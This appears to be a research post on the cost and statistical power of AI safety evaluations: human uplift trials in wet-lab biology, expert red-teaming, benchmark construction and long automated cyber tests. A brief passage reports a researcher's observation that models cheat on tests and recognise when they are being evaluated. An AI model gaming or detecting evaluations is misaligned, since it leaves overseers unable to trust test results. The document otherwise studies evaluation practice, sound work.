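Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the required number depends on the square of the gap. Extra participants bring diminishing returns, because precision improves only with the square root of their number. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives an example in which a study of 100 people has a 52% chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out results are). By the same calculation, the chance would be 81% with 200 people and 98% with 400.

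### Why 75 people per arm were too few

Active Site's planners expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. They chose a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power. The formula above gives 72 people per arm. Hong and colleagues used a slightly different version and got about 75. They aimed for 160 participants in total to allow for dropouts.

The 18.8% came from assumed success rates for the three tasks in the sequence. The planners assumed 53% for cell culture, close to the 55% that the internet-only arm achieved. But they assumed 58.5% for DNA assembly and 42% for virus production, where the arm achieved 18% and 12%. Only 6.6% completed all three tasks.

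Outside forecasters did better but were still too optimistic. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, which would have called for about 115 people per arm. Active Site couldn't have used these forecasts to plan the trial, since it only approached the forecasters in August, when the trial was well under way.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with a control-group success rate of 6.6%, the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 2 means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. For an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17.5%, the power was 73%.

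So few participants succeeded that the planned test was unreliable, and the team switched to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Fisher's test usually requires a few more participants than the formula gives, so the smallest sample sizes below are probably too low.

### The cost of detecting a doubling

To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the calculation is

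*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320

That makes 640 people across the two arms. The study doesn't need extra participants to allow for dropouts, because Active Site counted dropouts as failures and the 6.6% already includes them.

If every cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a study of 640 people at $12,400 each would cost about $8 million. At the other extreme, only the costs of participants' pay, devices and DNA sequencing would rise. Those came to about $4,000 per person in the estimates above. With the remaining costs fixed at about $1.3 million, the total would be $3.8 million. The table shows the cost under both assumptions for effects of different sizes.

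| Success rate with AI (6.6% without) | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power | Cost at 80% power, most costs fixed | Cost at 80% power, all costs growing with headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% (1.4 times) | 1,640 | 2,710 | $14.4 million | $40.7 million |
| 13.2% (2 times) | 320 | 530 | $3.8 million | $7.9 million |
| 19.8% (3 times) | 100 | 165 | $2.1 million | $2.5 million |
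| 33% (5 times) | 32 | 53 | $1.5 million | $0.8 million |

The cost of detecting a doubling is probably near the middle of its range. Active Site's rooms could not hold four times as many people, and the extra participants would need supervision and sample testing. If every cost except the core team's salaries grew with the number of participants, the trial would cost $5.3 million to $6.7 million. Running four or five rounds in the same rooms would save on rent, but participants in later rounds would probably be using newer models.

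### How large an effect matters?

Whether the extra millions are worth spending depends on how much a twofold uplift would add to risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site's 76 people per arm were more than enough to detect a fivefold effect. They were also nearly enough to detect a 15-percentage-point gain, which requires about 80 per arm and is METR's (2026) example of a result that would matter for policy.

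The trial was therefore too small to measure a modest effect, but it showed that a very large one was unlikely, at least for these tasks and the models of mid-2025. For $1.9 million, it gave a fairly clear answer to anyone worried mainly about a fivefold effect.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning a trial around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold effect. It recommends 95% power because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues are more worried about false alarms, which they think would set bad precedents in a young field. They want researchers to use a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% before making a new claim about AI's effects.

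Addressing either of these concerns costs about the same. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, a trial needs 530 people per arm at 95% power and the usual significance threshold, or 540 at 80% power and the stricter threshold. Combining 95% power with the stricter threshold takes about 800 per arm, which would cost $7.7 million to $19.9 million. For deciding whether to add safeguards, higher power seems the better use of the money, because a developer can relax safeguards that prove unnecessary. The stricter threshold makes more sense for a published claim that other people will rely on for years.

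Many published trials would meet neither standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list several with 8 to 25 people per condition, and a RAND study with four to six teams per condition. With ten people per condition, a trial that scores written plans has 80% power only for a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, a statistically significant difference. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, which was not significant, but that doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was no help. To support such a claim, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits that researchers set in advance.

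### Cheaper ways to get a clearer answer

#### Easier steps

A study needs fewer participants if it measures something that more people achieve. If AI raises the success rate by a quarter, detecting the increase takes about 4,000 people per arm when 6.6% succeed without AI, but only about 200 when 55% do, as in cell culture. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives this as the reason the study could detect differences better in single tasks and sub-steps than in the whole sequence.

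However, an early step may not predict the final result. In DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI arm reached each step except the last, where the internet-only arm was slightly ahead. Anyone who measured only the earlier steps would have concluded that AI helped people assemble DNA.

Researchers also have to choose the steps well. Active Site had registered one milestone for each task in advance, but most came too late in the procedure to separate people who had made good progress from people who had hardly started. The more detailed list of 22 steps did separate these two groups.

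#### Pooling the tasks

A statistical model can combine results from several tasks, on the assumption that AI's effects on them are related. For the core sequence alone, the AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. This range is about half as wide as the first on a logarithmic scale, the usual scale for ratios. Narrowing it that much with extra participants alone would have required a trial almost four times as large.

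But some of that precision comes from the model's assumptions. The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because the AI arm did better in four of the five single tasks, and the model uses those results to estimate success in the full sequence. Readers who doubt that single-task results are good evidence about completing all three core tasks have little reason to accept the change. Five tasks also provide less than five times as much information as one, because the same able people tend to succeed at several of them.

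#### Larger pilots

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to get a realistic success rate before the main trial. A dozen people are too few. If the true rate is 6.6%, there is a 44% chance that none of them succeeds, and one or two successes would also fit a rate of 18.8%. With 40 people, three or fewer would succeed 73% of the time if the true rate were 6.6%, but only 4% of the time if it were 18.8%.

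Forty people at $4,000 each would cost $160,000, about 8% of what Active Site spent. Spending this would not make the main trial's result more precise, but the team could have made the tasks easier or allowed more time.

A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilots to find badly designed tasks quickly. This could work for desk trials. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* treats simulated responses as a way to enlarge the study itself for little more than the cost of computing. An uplift study that did this would assume its own answer, because it is meant to find out how real people use the model. Simulated novices also can't make the physical mistakes that real ones make in a laboratory, such as contaminating a dish of cells.

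#### Staged product launches

Another interviewee pointed out that companies often release products to some users before others. Researchers can compare the two groups at little cost, and the samples may be enormous. This method suits questions about ordinary work, such as programming, but is much less useful for dangerous biology, because hardly any customers attempt it and the developer would not see their results.

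### Recruiting the right people

A large sample does not help much if it contains the wrong people. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, seven were at least partly about misuse by an attacker. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or other experts, whose motives and constraints are different. Most of the studies found participants through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches rather than by sampling from a defined population.

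A trial with 110 participants, the median for these studies, has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 75%, or from 6.6% to about 26%. Only three of the studies had more than 1,000 people. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they sometimes preferred a smaller, carefully chosen group because its results vary less and fewer people drop out. Such a group saves money, but its findings apply to a narrower range of people.

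Participants who stand in for attackers can bias the result in either direction. Someone paid by the hour may give up sooner than a determined attacker would, so a trial may understate what people can achieve. But half of Active Site's novices were studying or had studied a biological science, and most were undergraduates in the Boston area, so they probably did better than members of the public would have, with or without AI. In the internet-only arm, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. A different mix of recruits could therefore have changed that arm's success rate, which the power calculation depends on.

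Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often concern rare or hostile behaviour, while a trial is designed to measure the average effect. If AI made one novice in a hundred dangerous and did nothing for the other 99, a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss it. Detecting a difference in how much AI helps two halves of the participants takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

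### Why trials of expert teams cost more

Specialists are expensive and scarce. A team of three biologists, each paid $225 an hour for 148 hours, the average time Active Site's novices spent in the laboratory, would earn about $100,000, enough to pay about 30 novices. Active Site spent an estimated $612,000 on pay, devices and sequencing. The same amount would pay for six such teams, or three per arm, and a trial that small could detect only a difference of more than two standard deviations. Cutting the work to 40 hours per person would allow 11 teams per arm, but that may be too little time for a realistic project.

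Team members influence one another, so each team counts as one observation. A trial with 22 teams of three pays 66 people but yields only 22 observations.

Experts also differ from one another more than novices do. A biologist three years past her doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology may perform very differently at the same task, whatever tools they have. If the standard deviation of experts' scores is 1.5 times that of novices', a trial needs 2.25 times as many experts as novices to detect the same difference in scores. METR adds that research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight, which would raise the fixed cost too.

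A crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, needs far fewer participants. To detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, a study with two separate groups needs about 50 experts in total, while a crossover needs about ten if the experts' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6. Half of them should start with AI and half without, in case the first task makes the second easier. The researchers have to write two tasks of equal difficulty, and what an expert learns from the AI in the first task may still affect their work on the second.

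### Does expert uplift matter more?

The case for paying these higher costs is that models are likely to give dangerous help to experts before they can give it to novices. Experts know what to ask, and they can recognise a wrong answer and adapt a good one. A model may help trained people past their particular obstacles for a year or more before it can guide a beginner through a whole procedure. In that case, a developer that waited for a novice trial to show a large effect would act too late.

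Two historical cases give this view some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had people with graduate degrees running its programme. The person behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States was probably a senior biodefence researcher.

But there are far more novices than experts. If one American in a million would carry out a mass killing if able to, that would be about 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. For experts to add as much risk as novices, AI would have to raise each expert's chance of success 1,500 times as much as each novice's. If it raised each novice's chance by 0.01 percentage points, it would have to raise each expert's by 15 points.

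A gap that large is possible if novices have almost no chance even with AI. In Active Site's trial, about 6% completed a simplified sequence with the laboratory and materials supplied, and a real attack would be much harder. But novices may be catching up with experts in knowledge. On three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack and, probably wrongly, that they would do no more damage if they succeeded.

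Trials measure what people can do, not how many would try, so they can't settle the dispute alone. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes how to estimate risk from capability tests, using historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting. It notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take bioterrorism threats, especially from people acting alone.

Testing people with some training, such as the PhD students Active Site has suggested, may be a good compromise. It would give earlier warning than testing novices, and they would be easier to recruit than senior specialists. It could also be cheaper than a novice trial, because more participants would succeed without AI and so fewer would be needed to detect a doubling. If 30% succeeded without AI, detecting a doubling to 60% would take about 40 people per arm. Even at $70 an hour for 148 hours each,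 with the same fixed cost as before, the trial would cost about $2.2 million, compared with at least $3.8 million to detect a doubling among novices.

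## When do people cost more than computing?

People cost more than computing in almost every test that has participants or red-teamers. Computing can become the largest cost when a model works alone for hours on tasks that specialists have already built and that a program can grade.

### What the AI cost in Active Site's trial

Developers usually charge outside users for each token a model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text, often shorter than a word. In Active Site's eight-week wet-lab trial, the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, according to Hong and colleagues, and some people used almost none. Two of the 77 people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without trying the models, so the other 75 together used at most 105 million tokens. At an assumed price of $75 per million, those tokens would cost $7,875, or 0.4% of the trial's $1.9 million.

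A higher token price makes little difference. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, gives Anthropic's list prices for Claude Mythos Preview, a much later model, as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Even at the higher rate for every token, Active Site's bill would have been $13,125, under 1% of the budget.

The token count is less certain than the price. Hong and colleagues count tokens "generated", but don't say whether that includes the text the models read or the hidden reasoning some models produce before they answer. Each time a user adds a message to a long conversation, the model has to process the earlier messages again, and developers charge for that too. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so 75 people attending 37 sessions each would have sent about 64,000. The maximum of 105 million tokens is about 1,650 per prompt, which is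 plausible for an answer but low for a long conversation processed again each time, so the count probably leaves out most of that repeated processing.

If the models read 20 tokens for every one they wrote, the extra 2.1 billion tokens would add $52,500 at Mythos Preview's price for reading. The total would be about $66,000, or 3.5% of the budget. Active Site may instead have paid for subscriptions. Three subscriptions for each of the 77 people, at an assumed $20 to $200 a month each, would have cost $9,240 to $92,400 over two months. The top of that range is 5% of the budget and less than a fifth of the earlier estimate of participants' earnings.

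### Why people's time costs more

Participants sent the models 23 prompts in a four-hour session, or about one every ten minutes. The rest of the time they were reading, working at the bench or watching videos, and both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. On the $7,875 estimate, AI cost at most 71 cents for each hour its users attended, compared with about $22 an hour in pay and $84 an hour in total costs. A faster model would hardly have shortened the trial, because people would still have had to read the answers and cells would still have taken days to grow.

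The 76 people in the internet-only arm, who were not supposed to use AI, earned about $251,000 of the estimated $505,000 in pay. Their pay was roughly 32 times the token bill for the other arm.

Supervision also increases with the hours people work. Keeping two rooms open for another week would have required 80 more hours of safety officers' time, or $3,200 at the $40 an hour assumed earlier. By comparison, an average week of AI use cost at most about $1,000 for the whole arm.

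The gap between people and computing is even wider for specialists. A tester can buy another million tokens immediately, unless the developer limits access, but may wait weeks for another virologist. If each of the 5,000 hours of red-teaming on GPT-5 had used 90,000 tokens, about ten times the hourly rate of Active Site's heaviest user, the total would be 450 million tokens. At $75 per million, they would cost $33,750, about a tenth of the lowest estimate of the testers' fees.

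The participants in RAND's trial would have earned at least $35,000 for working on its cybersecurity challenges, while newer models worked on the same challenges alone for less than $20 in computing. However, testing models alone doesn't measure uplift.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has organised its testing around this difference in cost. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes red-teaming as more resource intensive than automated testing because of the human effort, and says that testers usually try each scenario only once. It considers human uplift studies too time-consuming to cover every field. AISI would start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, it would do some expert red-teaming and, if concern remained, several weeks of more intensive work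 that could include an uplift study.

Testing in stages saves money only if the automated tests are often reassuring. Now that models beat specialists on most biology benchmarks, automated tests in biology presumably raise concerns more often, and developers then have to pay for the later stages too.

### What it costs to build a benchmark

Righetti's METR post compares the cost of the Active Site trial with the costs of two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks ($2.9 million). If all of the $0.4 million went to specialists at $70 to $225 an hour, it paid for about 1,800 to 5,700 hours of work.

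The figure for LAB-Bench is probably too high. It matches a two-year grant of $2,946,250 that Open Philanthropy made to FutureHouse for "benchmarks", not for LAB-Bench alone (*FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*). Much of the money may have gone to other work, because the grant was awarded in March 2024 (Good Ventures, *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*) and LAB-Bench came out that July.

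Other grants suggest that costs in the millions are not unusual. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark* records a grant of $1.7 million over two years for a benchmark of how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research.

Adding a human comparison costs extra. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how well experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test as a group instead of alone. If the whole grant went to pay, it would cover 164 to 529 hours at the same hourly rates.

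Running a finished benchmark on another model is much cheaper. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, the company Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven popular benchmarks, and $1,485 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The o1 runs produced over 44 million tokens, eight times as many as GPT-4o, because o1 reasons at length before answering. Even so, they averaged about $395 per benchmark. At that price, the $0.4 million spent on the Virology Capabilities Test would pay for about 1,000 runs. This is a rough guide, because that test was not one of the seven.

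Some benchmarks also need materials that nobody on the team can write. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test.

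One developer told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself, using the open internet. That would replace the purchase with computing, but specialists would still have to confirm each flaw, and the search could affect systems whose owners had not agreed to a test.

### Long automated cyber tests

Axios also reports that good security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive to build because larger tests use more computing. The article doesn't give a total computing cost, and the prices AISI has published for single runs are low.

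In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave prices for a test on a simulated corporate network that specialists had built. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, nearly as many as all 75 users in Active Site's trial could have used in eight weeks. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI normally averages ten runs per model, so the Opus tests cost about $850 each.

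The Opus price works out at 85 cents per million tokens, although Crosley gives list prices of $5 for reading and $25 for writing. Most of the tokens must have been discounted, presumably because the model was rereading text it had already processed. Rereading would therefore probably have added less to Active Site's bill than the $52,500 calculated above.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulated attack. At the $100 an hour that Lyptus Research offered security professionals, that would cost $2,000, more than twice as much as ten Opus runs at $85 each. But none of the models with a published price finished the attack, so the two costs are not for the same result.

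More capable models cost more to run. A widely quoted estimate of $12,500 for one attempt with Mythos Preview assumes that Anthropic charged its highest rate for all 100 million tokens. Crosley, who had used that figure, now explains that it is a ceiling. Mythos Preview's list price is five times that of Opus, and multiplying the Opus price for a run by five gives about $425. AISI has not published a price for a run that completed the attack.

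#### Repeats and larger limits

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, explains how cheap runs can add up to a large bill. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive run cost less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 a run. Measuring a model reliably takes many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI's full set has 96 narrow cyber tasks, so ten attempts at each would cost about $9,600 per model at the average price.

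Testers could save money with a lower token limit, but they might miss what the model can do. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI has since run models with large token budgets in software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and found that fixed limits can understate their abilities there too.

Each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so further gains quickly become expensive. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The average run would then cost $250 instead of $10, and the 960 runs would cost $240,000.

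Irregular proposes choosing a limit by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $100 and two succeed, each success costs $50. Few attempts succeed when the limit is too low, but testers pay for runs that have already gone wrong when it is too high. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for comparing models, but a safety tester may need a higher one, because a single success on a very hard task can matter more than the average cost.

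The software around the model also affects the bill. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical tasks varied 33-fold in cost, depending on how the testers had set up the agent. In a larger project, 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. But running a frontier model once through GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829 before any discount for repeated text.

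A talk on FAR.AI's site, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, forecasts that thorough and timely testing may cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". At $9,600 per model, testing even 50 models a year would cost $480,000, so reaching the millions would take larger token limits or similar tests in several fields.

Testers may also have money for computing that they can't spend. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model with other testers and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large test.

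#### People still read the results

Automated tests also need staff to check the results. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have started to cheat more and to recognise when someone is testing them. If a researcher spent ten minutes checking each of the 960 runs, the work would take 160 hours and cost $15,840 at $99 an hour, more than the $9,600 for computing. Checking one run in ten would cost about $1,600, but could miss rare behaviour.

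Crosley describes a project in which AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. It spent less than £1,000 on tokens, but needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports. He also cites a challenge that took an expert about 12 hours and that GPT-5.5 solved in under 11 minutes. The model's run cost $1.73, while the expert's time would cost about $1,200 at $100 an hour.

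### Open problems in mathematics

A project outside safety testing gives a better idea of when computing costs more than people. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems in mathematics. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The benchmark needs no human markers and has no participants to pay.

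Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* sets a default budget of $300 per problem, or $20,400 per model for all 68 problems. Testing the five AIs in the paper would have cost up to $102,000, about as much as six months of one researcher's time at the $17,160 a month used earlier. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%).

Epoch AI also limits each attempt to 72 hours of working time. A model that used its full budget and all 72 hours would cost about $4 an hour, far less than a mathematician. The total is large because five models each work on 68 problems for up to 72 hours, and because few people are involved.

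The benchmark still depends on an expert, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who chose its 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty. If he spent ten minutes on each of the 652, the selection would have taken 109 hours, worth about $24,500 at $225 an hour. That is slightly more than the computing budget for one model but a quarter of the budget for five.

### Where the balance changes

A month of one researcher's time costs as much as 1,716 of AISI's average cyber runs, about 200 Opus runs on AISI's simulated network, or 57 of Epoch's mathematics problems at the full budget. If an automated test takes a month of staff time, its computing costs more than its staff only when it uses more runs or problems than that. Testing a single model on Epoch's 68 problems at the full budget costs more than the month of staff time, while 960 runs at AISI's average price cost less.

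These are list prices, which an outside tester would normally pay. A developer testing its own model pays only to run it, so its computing may cost less.

The table gives the largest cost of each kind of test, using published prices where they exist and the estimates above where they don't.

| Test | Largest cost | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab trial with novices | Staff, participants and laboratory | About $8,000 for AI out of $1.9 million |
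| Desk trial | Staff time | $103,000–326,000 for staff in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, and at most $44,000 for participants |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' fees | At least $350,000 for 5,000 hours on GPT-5, and about $34,000 for computing |
| Question benchmark, construction | Specialists' time | $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and up to $2.9 million for LAB-Bench |
| Question benchmark, another model | Computing | About $400 per benchmark with o1 |
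| Cyber tasks, construction | Security engineers' time | About $407,000 for Irregular's 226 challenges |
| Benchmark of unpublished software flaws | Buying the flaws | $50,000–100,000 each |
| Cyber tasks, 960 runs of up to 50 million tokens | Staff, if they check every run | $15,840 for checking and $9,600 for computing |
| Cyber tasks, 960 runs of up to 1.25 billion tokens | Computing | $240,000 |
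| Open mathematics problems, one model | Computing, once someone has chosen the problems | Up to $20,400 |

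## How does the bill change with each new model?

A developer's yearly bill for human trials depends more on how many trials it starts than on how many models it tests in them. A simple model of the cost is

*C* = *TF* + *Ma*

- *C* is the total cost for the year.
- *T* is the number of trials.
- *F* is the fixed cost of each trial, meaning everything needed to run it with a control arm but no AI arm.
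- *M* is the number of models tested in all the year's trials.
- *a* is the marginal cost of testing one more model.

The earlier estimates for Active Site's $1.9 million trial give rough values for *F* and *a*. Pay, devices and sequencing came to about $4,000 per participant, so an AI arm of about 76 people costs $0.3 million, which leaves $1.6 million for *F*. This assumes that other costs, such as rent and supervision, stay the same when the trial adds an arm. If every cost grew with headcount instead, *a* and *F* would both be $0.95 million. The actual values are probably between these two estimates.

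### Adding a model during a trial and after it

The size of *a* depends on whether the trial is still running. Righetti, describing a trial in progress, writes in the METR post that adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. For a trial that has ended, Paskov and colleagues quote a university researcher who says that when reviewers ask about another model, the only answer is to recruit a new group, which is "not necessarily realistic".

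During a trial, the team can let everyone in the AI arm use one more model. At the subscription prices assumed earlier, $20 to $200 a month, that costs $3,080 to $30,800 for 77 people over two months, or less than 2% of Active Site's budget. But the team gets only one result for the whole set of models. It can't work out each model's contribution from the records of who used what, because participants choose which models to use, and the most capable people may prefer the newest one.

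A developer may also update a model in the middle of a trial. Paskov and colleagues note that the comparison with the control arm can still be fair if the update reaches all participants at once. The trial then measures the effect of access to a changing system rather than to one fixed model.

A team can give each model its own arm and compare them all with one shared control arm. A trial of three models would have about 306 participants and cost $2.5 million to $3.8 million, compared with $5.7 million for three separate trials. But if the shared control arm does badly by chance, all three models will look helpful. Three comparisons at the usual 5% threshold also raise the risk of at least one false alarm to as much as 14%.

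Showing that one model helps more than another is even harder. If one model raises the success rate to 13.2% and another to 19.8%, a study needs about 490 people per arm to detect the difference, by the formula used earlier.

Anthropic's desk trial of Claude Mythos Preview had separate groups using that model and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared both with the same control group of six people. The ten people using Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $11,200 to $36,000 in pay. A second control group of the same size would have added $6,720 to $21,600.

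Testing a model released after the trial has ended raises both *T* and *M* by one, which adds the full $1.9 million unless the team reuses the old control results. A team that still has its rooms, staff and approvals would pay less.

### Three yearly budgets

The table applies the $1.9 million figure to a developer that releases six models a year.

| Plan | Calculation | Yearly cost to each developer |
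|---|---|---|
| One trial for each release | 6 × $1.9 million | $11.4 million |
| Two trials a year | 2 × $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
| Two trials a year, shared equally by four developers | $3.8 million ÷ 4 | $0.95 million |

The two cheaper plans provide less information because each trial still has a single AI arm. The developer learns whether the available models help people, but not which ones do. Giving all six models their own arms in two trials would cost $5.0 million to $7.6 million.

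The same applies when four developers share the trials. If each developer enters one model in each trial and wants its own result, the trials need eight AI arms in total. They then cost $5.6 million to $9.5 million altogether, or $1.4 million to $2.4 million per developer.

Six releases a year is a modest assumption. Anthropic released at least eight models between February and September 2026, and a trial for each would have cost $15.2 million. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2.

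All these budgets are also for trials as small as Active Site's. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost $3.8 million to $7.9 million, so two a year would cost $7.6 million to $15.8 million and six would cost $22.8 million to $47.4 million. Later trials might be cheaper, since the team can reuse its protocol and Righetti expects preparation to get faster.

### An eight-week trial and a launch in days

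Even a developer willing to pay $11.4 million could not run a trial before each release without delaying the release. Participants in Active Site's trial worked for eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. The longest documented pre-release access to a recent model in miclchen's list was the four weeks METR had with GPT-5.

Evaluators can also lack time for tests without participants. According to the same list, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

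Anthropic gains time by starting its shorter human tests before the model is finished. The people who tested Mythos Preview used an earlier version, and Anthropic compared the two versions' scores on automated tests to check that the earlier one was about as capable. In June, it also used an earlier version for the Mythos 5 tests, but it made no direct comparison and expected the versions to be broadly similar. Starting early costs nothing extra, but the result applies to the released model only if the last stage of training added little capability. That is harder to assume for a trial that has to start eight weeks or more before the launch.

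#### Righetti's proposal

Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule from model releases, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, while developers continue to run benchmarks on every model. The trial results would help interpret the benchmark scores. If novices gain little from a model with a certain score, a later model with a similar score is probably no more helpful to them.

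It would take time to establish that link, because two trials a year provide four data points after two years, each with a wide margin of error. And if new models already get nearly full marks, the scores can't show which of them would help people more.

The proposal also depends on the developer being able to at least partly reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, provided misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if the developer can't withdraw the model, if the stakes are too high or if the next trial is too far off. Developers that publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't recall downloaded copies, so they would need the trial result before the release.

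If an eight-week trial starts every 26 weeks, a new model's trial ends an average of 21 weeks after its release, or up to 34 weeks if the model came out just after the previous trial started. Analysis takes additional time. Anthropic took about that long to go from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a trial result could easily describe a model that the company has already replaced twice. Four trials a year would cut the average wait to about 14 weeks and cost $7.6 million.

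#### A continuous trial

If policymakers needed continuous evidence for a period, Righetti suggests a trial that keeps recruiting and observes new participants as new models come out. If such a trial had 306 participants, as many as two ordinary trials, and about six started each week, around 47 people would be in the laboratory at any time instead of 153. The organisers could therefore rent smaller rooms for longer. They could also employ an experienced team all year and see whether people without AI were getting better at the tasks.

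The disadvantage is that few people would use each model. If a new model replaced the old one every eight weeks, only about 24 people would start in each arm during that time. By the earlier calculations, a trial needs 32 per arm to detect even a fivefold effect on the main outcome. A continuous trial of this size could show a trend over a year or two, but a developer couldn't use it to determine whether its latest model was safe to release.

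### Which tests Anthropic repeated in 2026

Anthropic's system cards are the best public record of when a developer pays for human testing again. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a human uplift trial. Anthropic hired the participants through Mercor and SepalAI, a similar agency, and had the consultancy Deloitte grade their work.

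At first, Anthropic repeated this kind of test for successive Opus models. For Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it ran two uplift trials and two rounds of red-teaming, one of them with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since the spring, it has mostly reserved human tests for its stronger Mythos models. In September, Anthropic said it may skip uplift trials and other demanding work for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

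The table shows estimated earnings for the participants in five rounds of testing, not counting red-teamers and graders. The estimates are based on the assumptions that everyone worked 16 hours, the limit Anthropic gave for several of the tests, and that each biologist in the team exercises had one partner.

| Model | Human tests reported | Participants | Hours | Pay at $70 to $225 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
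| Mythos Preview, April | Two uplift trials and expert red-teaming | 38 | 608 | $42,600–136,800 |
| Opus 4.8, May | None | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Mythos 5, June | Two uplift trials, a team exercise and expert red-teaming | 37 | 592 | $41,400–133,200 |
| Opus 5, July | None | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | A team exercise, and red-teaming by experts and non-experts | 10 | 160 | $11,200–36,000 |

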